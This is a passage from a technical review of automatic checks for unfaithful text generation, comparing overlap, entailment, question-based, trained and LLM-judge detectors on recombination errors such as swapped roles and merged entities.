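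BUMP provides unusually controlled evidence that word overlap becomes much less sensitive to errors when the wrong word comes from the source. It doesn't show how often the twelve checks miss errors in current models' summaries, because the checks date from 2022 or earlier, people wrote the errors, and a summarisation model assigned the edited summaries lower probability than its own output.

### Predicting a hidden word

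A newer approach tests whether the source makes each word of the output predictable. Yamada and Arase, who published their detector in August 2026, fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a small language model with 0.4 billion parameters, on RAGTruth's question answers and news summaries. The detector works as follows:

1. It hides one token of the output.
2. The model reads the source and the rest of the output, and produces a vector for the gap.
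3. The detector finds the source token whose vector is most similar.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold of 0.68, it flags the hidden token. It flags a whole word only if it has flagged all the word's tokens.

Training rewarded the model for high similarity when the hidden text was faithful and low similarity when it was hallucinated. The detector also shows which source word it matched, so a reader knows where to look.

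Recall, measured as the share of wrongly generated characters that the detector flagged, varied greatly by type of error:

| RAGTruth label | Answers to questions | News summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 14.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | None in the test set | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Evident baseless information | 87.6% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless information | 91.2% | 37.7% | 82.9% |

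The detector's overall recall was 82.7% for answers and 38.0% for summaries. Recall was lower for summaries partly because conflicts make up a much larger share of their errors. In both tasks, more than half of what the detector flagged was faithful.

Yamada and Arase suggest that baseless information stands out because the source contains nothing similar. A conflict usually concerns something the source does discuss, so the detector finds a closely related passage and treats the conflicting word as faithful. In one of their two examples, the answer about employment laws, the detector matched "twenty" to "four" with a similarity of 0.471 and correctly flagged it. In the other, the summary about the pharmacists' association, it matched "urged" to "oppose" at 0.787 and did not flag it. That score is higher than the 0.723 it gave to a correct paraphrase, "found" for "located".

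A more basic problem is that the detector hides a word before scoring it, so the gap's score doesn't depend on which word the output contained. If "5" and "2" are each one token, the gap in "Alder sued Birch for $_ million" gets the same score whichever number was there. The detector tests whether the source offers something that fits the gap, but not whether the model wrote it. A wrong word can still affect the scores of its neighbours, because it is visible when they are hidden.

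Not all of these conflicts are recombination errors, but there is little reason to expect better recall on those that are, because an error made from the source's own words gives the detector at least as much related text to match.

### What overlap checks do well

Many errors introduce words that are not in the source. Overlap checks can find these errors without labelled examples or a large model, and the user can see exactly which word caused an alert.

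Entity matching applies the idea to names, places, dates and quantities. A program identifies the entities in the output and looks for each one in the source. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, turned this into a risk score:

risk = (1 − entities in the summary that are also in the source ÷ all entities in the summary) × 100

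"Alder Ltd sued Cedar Ltd for $5 million" has three entities, and one of them, Cedar Ltd, isn't in the invented source, so the risk is 33. "Birch Ltd sued Alder Ltd for $5 million" has a risk of 0 because all three of its entities are in the source.

Three annotators examined 290 entities in 50 machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Of the entities not in the article, 71% were hallucinations. Readers could infer the rest, such as "USA" from "New York". Of the entities in the article, about 90% were used correctly.

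A name that doesn't appear in the article is therefore a strong warning sign, but a summary can also misuse names that do appear. The percentages imply roughly 42 hallucinated entities and 23 taken from the article but misused. Entity matching would miss all 23, about a third of the wrong entities. The proportion it misses is probably higher in ordinary summaries, because the researchers deliberately included many entities without an exact match in the article.

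Overlap also works well when unsupported texts share fewer words with their sources. In *TRUE*, the single-word score reached a ROC AUC of 86.4% on BEGIN, a dataset of chatbot replies based on short passages, while the two best entailment checks scored 82.6% and 82.0%. Supported replies had an average overlap of 0.55 with their passages, compared with 0.21 for unsupported ones. The same score was useless on PAWS, where the corresponding averages were 0.938 and 0.934.

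Studies of models also connect copying with fewer errors. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues removed half the weights from several models in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*. The pruned models hallucinated less, and their summaries shared more words with the source. The researchers suggest the greater overlap could explain the improvement, but it might also be a side effect.

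### Choosing outputs by overlap

A developer can also generate several outputs and keep the one with the most overlap. This should reduce the total number of errors, but recombination errors may make up more of those that remain. Let R be the number of recombination errors and N the number of errors that use new words. If selection removes a share p of the second group and leaves the first unchanged, recombination errors become this share of the total:

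R ÷ (R + (1 − p) × N)

Suppose a batch of summaries has 10 recombination errors and 30 errors with new words. Using an overlap check to remove 80% of the errors with new words reduces the total from 40 to 16, but raises the share of recombination errors from 25% to 62.5%. A second overlap check will find few of the remaining errors.

However, selection may change R. A candidate with only familiar names could put them in the wrong roles, which would increase R. A candidate that copies whole sentences has fewer chances to rearrange facts, which would reduce R.

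No published study seems to have counted both groups of errors before and after selection, but Akani and colleagues provide enough figures for a rough estimate. They generated 77 candidate summaries for each article, kept those with the lowest entity risk and chose the most probable of these. On XSum, the set of one-sentence BBC summaries, the average risk was 6.9, compared with 27.7 for a standard way of generating one summary. Two annotators then checked the entities in summaries of ten articles:

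| | Standard summary | Lowest entity risk |
|---|---|---|
| Entities not in the article (full test set) | 27.7% | 6.9% |
| Entities used incorrectly (ten articles) | 51.3% | 38.3% |
| Incorrect entities that must have come from the article | At least 46% | At least 82% |

The last row assumes that the ten articles are typical. Even if every entity from outside the article was wrong, those entities would account for only 6.9 of the 38.3 percentage points after selection. The rest must be entities from the article used in the wrong context. The formula predicts this pattern, but ten articles are far too few to establish it, and the annotators often disagreed before they discussed their labels.

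Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, tested copying more directly. They first found that, among the six models in RAGTruth's question-answering data, those that copied more tended to hallucinate less. They then compared an ordinary prompt, which told a model to rely strictly on the source, with three methods that encourage copying:

- Ordering: the model selects sentences from the source and puts them in order.
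- Linking: the model also writes transitions of up to 15 words between the copied sentences.
- Refining: the model writes an answer and revises it until it copies enough.

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the answers in pairs for two types of error. "Twist" errors alter key information from the source, such as a number or subject. "Causal" errors join unrelated parts of the source to reach an unsupported conclusion. Both are close to recombination errors, though they can include new words. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, so a higher number means that an answer won more comparisons. These are the averages for both types of error across three datasets:

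| Model | Ordinary prompt | Ordering | Linking | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1493 | 1509 | 1528 | 1546 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1536 | 1542 | 1387 | 1550 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1502 | 1557 | 1449 | 1550 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1477 | 1573 | 1390 | 1583 |

Ordering and refining did better than the ordinary prompt for every model, so more copying doesn't have to mean more errors of these types. Linking also copies heavily, but it did worse than the ordinary prompt for three of the four models. Ordering and linking copied the same kind of material, which suggests that the new transitions caused linking's worse results. A short phrase such as "as a result" can create a false connection between two accurate sentences.

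Elo ratings measure only relative performance, so they can't show how many errors remained or what share were recombinations. They also depend on the judgement of one language model. Two trained checks, MiniCheck and AlignScore, gave results that differed from that judgement. With all four models, the checks' average score was higher for linking than for the ordinary prompt.

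## Checks that test entailment

"Birch sued Alder" and "Alder sued Birch" contain the same words, so an overlap check has little basis for telling them apart. An entailment check instead estimates whether the claim follows from the source.

Developers usually start with a model trained for natural language inference (NLI). Each training example pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. To check a claim in a generated text, a program uses the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The score is the model's probability for "entailment", and the other two labels count as unsupported.

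In theory, an entailment check solves both problems with overlap checks. The model can accept "took Birch to court" as a paraphrase of "sued Birch". It also reads the words in order, including "not" and "by", so it has the information it needs to reject a swap. But it may not learn to use that information if its training examples don't require it.

### A shortcut in the training data

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) suspected that NLI models learn to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In MNLI, a standard training set with 392,702 examples, they found 2,158 cases where this shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it doesn't. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle these with an extra rule about "not" and still learn nothing about who did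 what to whom.

Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. The shortcut works for half of the templates and fails for the other half. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model can't reject a swap just because it sounds absurd. They then tested four models trained on MNLI. BERT scored 84% on MNLI itself, but did badly on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow:

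| Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| The actor and the doctor saw the artist. | The actor saw the doctor. | 39% |
| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0% |
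| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

HANS is a set of sentence pairs that tests for small recombination errors, including swapped roles, a dropped condition and a dropped hedge. BERT answered "entailment" to almost everything, so it was nearly always right when the hypothesis did follow. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, compared with 50% for guessing. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed, so they don't seem to have assumed that shared words meant entailment.

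Better training data largely fixed the problem. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI. It recognised every subject-object swap even when the added examples contained none. But in that version of the experiment it also rejected correct inferences, accepting only 20% of hypotheses like "The judges saw the athlete" when the premise began "The athlete who the judges saw". A check that made this error would flag harmless rewording.

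Later models do better on a related task. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, tested models on 373 news sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect machine-written summary sentence. A model had to score the correct one higher. After training on MNLI, BERT did so 72.3% of the time, RoBERTa 78.3% and ELECTRA 82.0%, compared with 83.9% for people. But the researchers also found wrong subject-object pairs that an MNLI model scored highly because the words matched. Choosing the better of two sentences is also easier than judging one alone, so these results can't substitute for HANS scores.

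### FactCC: training on planted errors

Another approach is to train a model on the errors it should catch. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, created about a million examples for their check, FactCC:

1. A program picks a sentence from a news article.
2. It makes correct versions by keeping the sentence or translating it into another language and back.
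3. It makes incorrect versions by replacing a name or number with another from the same article, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing "not".
4. BERT learns to tell the correct versions from the incorrect ones, with the article as context.

The replacement names and numbers come from the article, so almost all of these planted errors are recombination errors. In one, a $12.6 million debt becomes $3.45 million.

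FactCC should therefore be able to catch misplaced names, misattached numbers and reversed negations. Its training doesn't cover dropped hedges or conditions, and it replaces only one name at a time, so it doesn't produce full swaps like "Birch sued Alder". Because FactCC judges each summary sentence separately, it can't tell when "he" refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence or when events are in the wrong order.

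On 503 sentences from real summarisers, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%. BERT trained on MNLI reached 52%, barely better than guessing. A version of FactCC caught the false claim that Angela Moore was at home "enjoying time with his grandchildren". In the article, Moore is a publicist who said this about the musician B.B. King. Only about 15% of the 503 sentences contain an error, so these accuracy figures depend on roughly 75 faulty sentences.

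That version also highlights the relevant parts of the article and the claim. Annotators who saw the highlights worked 21% faster and agreed with one another more often, though their agreement was still low.

### DAE: checking grammatical links

Goyal and Durrett break a sentence into the grammatical links between its words. Their check, dependency arc entailment (DAE), estimates whether the source supports each link. For "Birch sued Alder for $5 million", the main links are:

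| Link | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| sued → Birch (subject) | No |
| sued → Alder (object) | No |
| sued → $5 million (amount) | Yes |

The sentence's score is the average over its links:

score = (1 ÷ |L|) × Σ_ℓ p(ℓ)

L is the set of links, and p(ℓ) is the estimated probability that the source supports link ℓ. With perfect estimates, the swapped claim scores 1/3 and the true one scores 1. The user can also see which links caused the low score.

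Links record who did what, so DAE is well suited to detecting swapped roles and misattached numbers. But averaging the link scores can hide an error in a long sentence. If 18 of 20 links have full support and two have none, the score is still 0.90. Using the lowest link score would avoid this, but the researchers found it too unstable.

The links don't record negation or words such as "some", so DAE can detect a dropped "not" only if the surrounding text changes how the model represents the linked words. Merges are even harder to detect. "Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970" combines facts about two men, and each link is true of one of them.

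DAE's results on real summaries don't fully match its apparent strengths. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) compares a later version of DAE with the human labels in FRANK. DAE was best at detecting information from outside the article and poor at detecting errors within statements or in the connections between them. Guo and colleagues attribute this weakness to DAE scoring each link separately. That could explain the trouble with connections, but a wrong subject involves a single link, which DAE should be able to reject. They measured performance on each type of error indirectly, by reversing the labels for that type and checking how DAE's correlation with human judgements changed.

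### SummaC: comparing pairs of sentences

NLI models learn mostly from pairs of sentences and can fail when the premise is a whole article. Laban and colleagues give an example in which a model put the probability that a document entailed a summary at 0.91, although the last of the summary's three sentences had no support. SummaC instead compares every document sentence with every summary sentence:

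| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, averages the highest scores, which gives 0.67 here. If E_ij is the entailment probability for document sentence i and summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

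score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ_j max_i E_ij

The low score in the last column shows which sentence to distrust. But a single false match is enough to make an unsupported sentence look supported, and false matches are more likely in longer documents. If each of M document sentences independently had a probability p of a false match, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − p)^M, or about 40% for p = 1% and M = 50.

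A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores in a column. It sorts them into 50 ranges and uses 10,000 of FactCC's examples to learn how much weight to give each range. Its balanced accuracy on six datasets was 74.4%, 5 points better than earlier checks.

SummaC can detect a swap, a dropped "not" or a misattached number within one sentence, as long as the underlying NLI model doesn't rely on the word-matching shortcut. It has trouble with claims that combine source sentences. "Alder, which pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022, sued Birch" mixes up two companies and should get a low score because no single source sentence supports it, but a correct combination of two facts would get a low score for the same reason. If the writer splits the false claim into "Alder sued Birch. Alder pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022", each sentence can match a different source sentence and pass.

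### Checks that ask questions

A related group of checks tests support through questions. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, reasoned that a summary and its source should give similar answers to the same question. For the claim "Birch sued Alder", such a check could work as follows:

1. It selects a phrase from the claim, such as "Birch".
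2. One model writes a question that the phrase answers: "Who sued Alder?"
3. Another model answers the question from the source.
4. The check compares the two answers.

The source doesn't mention anyone suing Alder, so the model in step 3 should find no answer. If it has to give one, it may choose "Birch", the other company in the sentence, and the check will miss the error. This helps explain the finding in *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) that these checks depend heavily on how they write questions and whether they recognise unanswerable ones. Improving such components gave QAFactEval an average gain of 14% over earlier question-based checks. Combining it with an entailment check improved the results further, which suggests that the two methods catch partly different errors.

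This method works well for misattached numbers. The question "How much did Alder sue Birch for?" has the answer $5 million in the source and $2 million in the false claim. Dropped words are harder to catch, because the questions are mostly about names and noun phrases. The claim "The court ordered Birch to pay" could lead to the question "Whom did the court order to pay?" A model that misses the "not" in the source would answer "Birch" from the source too.

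### Recall by type of error

Tang and colleagues measured how many errors of each type these checks caught. The table gives their recall for errors in noun phrases, such as names and descriptions, with the number of summaries in brackets:

| Check | CNN/DailyMail: intrinsic (183) | CNN/DailyMail: extrinsic (220) | XSum: intrinsic (196) | XSum: extrinsic (434) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 59.6% | 67.7% | Not compared | Not compared |
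| QuestEval | 62.8% | 72.3% | 33.2% | 40.6% |
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1% | 81.8% | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.8% | 76.4% | 54.1% | 64.5% |
| QAFactEval | 56.3% | 79.1% | 66.8% | 55.1% |

(QuestEval is another question-based check. The researchers left out DAE's XSum results because its training data included some of those summaries.)

All five checks caught fewer intrinsic errors than extrinsic ones on CNN/DailyMail. But on XSum, QAFactEval did better on intrinsic errors, and SummaC-ZS did about equally well on both.

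The groups are small enough for chance to matter. For a recall of r measured on n independent summaries, an approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

For QAFactEval, the gap between intrinsic and extrinsic errors is 23 points on CNN/DailyMail, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and 12 points in the opposite direction on XSum, with a margin of about 8, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The comparison is less certain for predicates, the part of a statement about what happened, because CNN/DailyMail has only 60 summaries with an intrinsic predicate error. With a sample that small, a recall of 50% has a margin of about 13 points. SummaC-ZS shows almost no gap there, at 71.7% for intrinsic errors and 72.1% for extrinsic ones.

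The labels are a bigger concern. About 79% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in this analysis came from the oldest summarisers. Most of these must be from FRANK, because the other datasets with suitable labels contain only 50 such summaries. Tang and colleagues count all of FRANK's entity errors as extrinsic, so the extrinsic column may include many swapped names. FRANK adds only errors in circumstances and references to the intrinsic column. The 23-point gap therefore doesn't show that QAFactEval misses more swapped names than invented ones.

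The XSum labels are cleaner, but the summaries reword the article more, so even accurate ones tend to get low scores. The researchers chose lower thresholds on average for XSum to avoid flagging too many accurate summaries. The lower thresholds may be why all four checks caught fewer extrinsic noun-phrase errors there than on CNN/DailyMail, but they don't explain why QAFactEval caught more intrinsic ones.

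About 90% of the summaries in both groups came from summarisers older than BART, PEGASUS and T5. Errors by newer systems seem harder to detect. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval's balanced accuracy was 80.3% for the oldest systems and 61.6% for the newest.

### MiniCheck and LettuceDetect

Newer checks use more realistic training data. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model trained on errors that GPT-4 helped construct. It learns from these examples to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several source sentences, so it should handle correct combinations better than SummaC and could catch a merge within a single claim. The 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets at 1/400 of the cost. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result doesn't show how MiniCheck compares with current models.

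LettuceDetect, by Kovács and Recski, was trained on the real errors that people marked in RAGTruth, with no separate NLI training. It takes the question, the passages and the answer together and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens above 50% into a single marked span. It can process 4,096 tokens at once, which is more than the longest RAGTruth example and eight times BERT's limit.

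This design can mark a misplaced name or number but, like RAGTruth's annotators, it can't mark a word that the answer leaves out.

The researchers report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are wrong) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Task | Precision per response | Recall per response | F1 per response | Recall of marked characters |
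|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 65.9% | 75.0% | 70.2% | 62.1% |
| Describing a business | 90.5% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| Summarising news | 64.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 35.5% |
| All tasks | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% | 54.0% |

The model missed 44% of the summaries that contained an error. Other trained checks have the same weakness. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, with other methods. RAG-HAT had the highest average F1 across the three tasks but still missed 40% of the faulty summaries.

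Conflicts make up a larger share of the errors in summaries than in answers to questions. If conflicts are harder to detect, that could explain the low recall for summaries. But the two tasks differ in other ways too, and neither study reports recall for conflicts separately.

The closest evidence comes from Yamada and Arase's detector, which uses the same base model as LettuceDetect and was also trained on RAGTruth. It caught a far smaller share of conflicts than of baseless information. LettuceDetect may do better on conflicts because its input includes the word it is classifying, which the other detector's input does not.

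### From planted errors to real ones

Artificial errors are cheap to produce, but a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. Goyal and Durrett trained the same model on two kinds of error. In one set, a program had swapped words of the same grammatical type. The other came from the weaker outputs of a paraphrasing model. These are the shares of links that each version judged correctly:

| Training errors | Test: swapped words | Test: paraphrasing model's output | Test: correct synonyms |
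|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 98.5% | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Paraphrasing model's errors | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% |

The version trained on swaps was almost perfect on new swaps. On the paraphrasing model's output, it scored slightly below the 72.7% that accepting every link would have achieved. It also rejected about 70% of the links in the synonym test, all of which were correct. In its training data, every link that differed from the original sentence was wrong, and the model seems to have learned to treat any new wording as a sign of error.

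Training on the paraphrasing model's errors generalized much better, even to artificial swaps. Those errors were also labeled automatically, but the labels agreed with human labels 82% of the time in a sample of 100 sentence pairs.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared planted errors like FactCC's with the errors real summarisers make. Most of the real errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries were intrinsic, and they often came from shortening or combining sentences. One summary described two boys from Delaware as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The planted errors included few of this type apart from changed pronouns. On XSum, 60% of the errors by the summariser BART were extrinsic, a type that FactCC's swaps don't imitate.

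Checks trained on the planted errors did poorly on real ones. Training on real errors didn't fully solve the problem either, because a check trained on human-labelled XSum summaries didn't transfer well to CNN/DailyMail. These findings are compatible with FactCC's earlier success. Training on planted errors prepared it better than training on MNLI did, but it was tested on summaries that stayed close to the article's wording.

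More recent figures seem to show a similar drop for MiniCheck. Harary and colleagues tested it on summaries that a language model had deliberately edited, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, and on natural errors from RAGTruth. Its F1 for unsupported text was 72.9% on the edited summaries and 33.3% on the natural errors.

Much of that difference could come from the share of unsupported texts in each test. Suppose a check catches 70% of unsupported texts and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones. If half of the texts are unsupported, its precision is 78% and its F1 is 74%. If only 10% are, the same check's precision falls to 28% and its F1 to 40%. The researchers balanced the edited set, but they don't describe doing so for RAGTruth.

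They also tested the beginnings of sentences, whereas MiniCheck was trained on complete claims. Their own model, trained on sentence beginnings with both natural and artificial errors, scored 78.1% on the edited summaries and 47.6% on RAGTruth. Artificial training data therefore can't be the only reason for MiniCheck's lower score.

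## Language models as judges

The checks described so far compare words or rely on a model trained for the task. An LLM judge needs only a prompt that contains the source, the text to check and a question such as "Does the source support every statement?" Because the judge reads both texts in full and in order, it has enough information to catch any kind of recombination error. Whether it does depends partly on the answer format the developer requests.

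### Four ways to set up a judge

Suppose the source consists of the report about Alder Ltd's lawsuit and the separate document about Alder Inc's guilty plea. A summary of the lawsuit reads "Birch sued Alder. Alder pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022." The first sentence swaps the parties and the second merges two companies. Judges with different instructions could respond as follows:

| Set-up | A possible response |
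|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole text | Unsupported |
| A verdict on each claim | First claim unsupported, second claim supported |
| Marking the wrong words | "Birch" and "Alder" marked in the first sentence |
| Reasoning before the verdict | The source has Alder Ltd suing Birch, and the guilty plea belongs to another company, so the summary is unsupported |

Asking for a single verdict on a whole response takes little compute and lets the judge consider how the sentences connect. But the verdict doesn't show where the problem is, and the judge can easily miss one small error in a long text. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for one verdict on each RAGTruth response. The model caught 91% of the responses with one passage marked as faulty and 99% of those with two or more.

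Judging each claim separately makes small errors harder to overlook. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) includes a prompt that has the model give a verdict on every summary sentence, along with the error type, the relevant source sentences and a reason. The sample reason describes a swapped role, in which the source has A causing B and the summary has A resulting from B. In another prompt, a judge makes the final decision after reading arguments from two other judges, an "advocate" and a "skeptic". *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, also works sentence by sentence and has categories for speaker errors.

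Like FActScore, however, this method can miss errors that merge different people or put events in the wrong order, because each claim loses its context. The second claim in the table above passes for this reason.

Marking the words that are wrong shows an editor where to look but, as with LettuceDetect, doesn't work for words that the text leaves out, such as "according to Alder". A model asked to correct the text can put the missing words back. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to name the type of error, mark the wrong words and correct the text in one response. On its own test set, the 14-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 76% for the marked words and 78% for the corrections.

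A judge that reasons first can find the relevant source sentence and compare the roles, numbers and conditions before it answers. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of output on a small model they had trained to classify errors. The model scored 91% when it quoted evidence, went through the text sentence by sentence, and justified and corrected its findings. It scored 70% without the quoted evidence and 21% with only a label. A large judge that already reasons well may gain less. Reasoning can also lead a judge away from the source, as the tests with altered answers below show.

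### What the judge needs to see

Some developers show the judge only the question and the answer. The judge then can't detect recombination errors, because without the source, "Birch sued Alder" is as plausible as "Alder sued Birch".

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges with and without the source. The judges' prices varied by a factor of 10 to 17. On a benchmark of labelled claims, balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. In one RAGTruth case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the answer was that the passages didn't give the cost. A judge that received only the answer found no error in three attempts. With the passages, it cited one that gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

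The judge may not need the whole source. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of the recall. Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint also cut false alarms by about 14%. But these figures cover errors of all kinds, and trimming the source could make it harder to catch claims that merge two people. If the shortened source leaves out the passage showing that two people are called Dick Hanley, the judge can't detect that a biography has combined them.

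A reference summary is a poor substitute for the source. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision the article had provided. One likely reason is that the judge starts flagging accurate details that the reference omits.

### The early record

Tang and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a judge with four prompts, using summaries by systems that predate it. Two prompts asked for a yes or no, one of them after step-by-step reasoning. The others asked for a score. These are the shares of errors in noun phrases that each version caught, with the number of summaries in brackets:

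| Prompt | CNN/DailyMail: intrinsic (183) | CNN/DailyMail: extrinsic (220) | XSum: intrinsic (196) | XSum: extrinsic (434) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 56.3% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 74.2% |
| Reasoning, then yes or no | 54.1% | 61.8% | 83.2% | 77.2% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 65.0% | 71.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 65.0% | 68.2% | 66.8% | 64.7% |

With every prompt, ChatGPT caught a smaller share of intrinsic errors than extrinsic ones on CNN/DailyMail and a larger share on XSum. Most of these gaps could be chance. Only the nine-point gap for the plain yes-or-no prompt on XSum exceeds its margin of error of about seven points. The CNN/DailyMail labels also count many swapped names as extrinsic. The table therefore doesn't establish whether recombination errors are harder or easier for ChatGPT to catch than invented facts.

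The high recall on XSum came with many false alarms. The version that reasoned first had a balanced accuracy there of 50% to 61%, depending on the age of the summariser. A judge that catches 83% of unsupported texts and has a balanced accuracy of 61% passes only 2 × 61 − 83 = 39% of supported texts, so it wrongly flags about six in ten.

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) reports results by type of edit for models of the same period. They generally had the most trouble with changed entities and words replaced by their opposites. Inserted facts and negations were easier. But a changed entity could be a name from the source or a new one, so this isn't a direct test of swaps either.

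### FaithBench

A widely cited benchmark from 2024 makes LLM judges look almost useless. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had people annotate 660 summaries, written by ten models from 66 passages. Some of the passages were traps, which combined information about two unrelated people in the same profession to provoke a merge. The automatic checks did little better than guessing:

| Check | Balanced accuracy |
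|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 56.3% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 53.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge | 44.9% |
| MiniCheck (best of three versions) | 55.0% |

These figures are low partly because of how the researchers chose the summaries. They wanted to spend their annotators' time on difficult cases, so they first ran five automatic checks, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, and kept a passage only if the checks disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. When the checks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so this selection guarantees many mistakes.

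If a judge gets 95% of 900 easy summaries right and 50% of 100 hard ones, its accuracy is 90.5% on all 1,000 but 50% on a benchmark made only from the hard ones. FaithBench is useful for studying difficult cases, but its figures don't estimate how often a judge is right in ordinary use.

Bao and colleagues also don't report separate results for the passages about two people. The judges, all of which are now old models, may well have missed some merges in the summaries, but the overall scores don't show how many.

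### When the source says something unexpected

A language model acting as a judge draws on its training data as well as the source. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage, and a judge that relies on its training could approve it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this tendency in a simpler task, grading answers to questions. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. The test has three steps:

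1. The researchers replace the reference with a wrong answer. For a question about a goalkeeper, "Gianluigi Buffon" might become "Jens Lehmann", a plausible alternative, or a random name from the dataset.
2. They write one candidate that matches the new reference and one that matches the original.
3. A judge that follows the reference should accept the first candidate and reject the second.

These are the results with random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions:

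| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the altered reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, since half of them match the reference. Lee and colleagues found that the biggest losses came from judges rejecting candidates that did match. Llama's score is below 50%, so it must also have accepted some candidates that contradicted the reference.

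Several results suggest that the judge's prior knowledge causes the loss. The loss almost disappeared when the altered reference agreed with that knowledge. It was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly, and larger when the replacement was a famous name.

A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points, apparently because it gave the model more opportunity to draw on its prior knowledge rather than the reference. When the replacements were plausible, reasoning helped slightly.

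Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't remove the problem. Some of their comparisons between small and large models fit that conclusion, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so the newest judges may not share GPT-4o's weakness.

The study didn't test summaries, but a judge that showed the same tendency when judging them could reject an accurate summary of a surprising source or approve a recombination error that happens to be true. A judge might well approve the RAGTruth answer about employment laws, because its claim about the FEHA was nearly true, though the source didn't support it.

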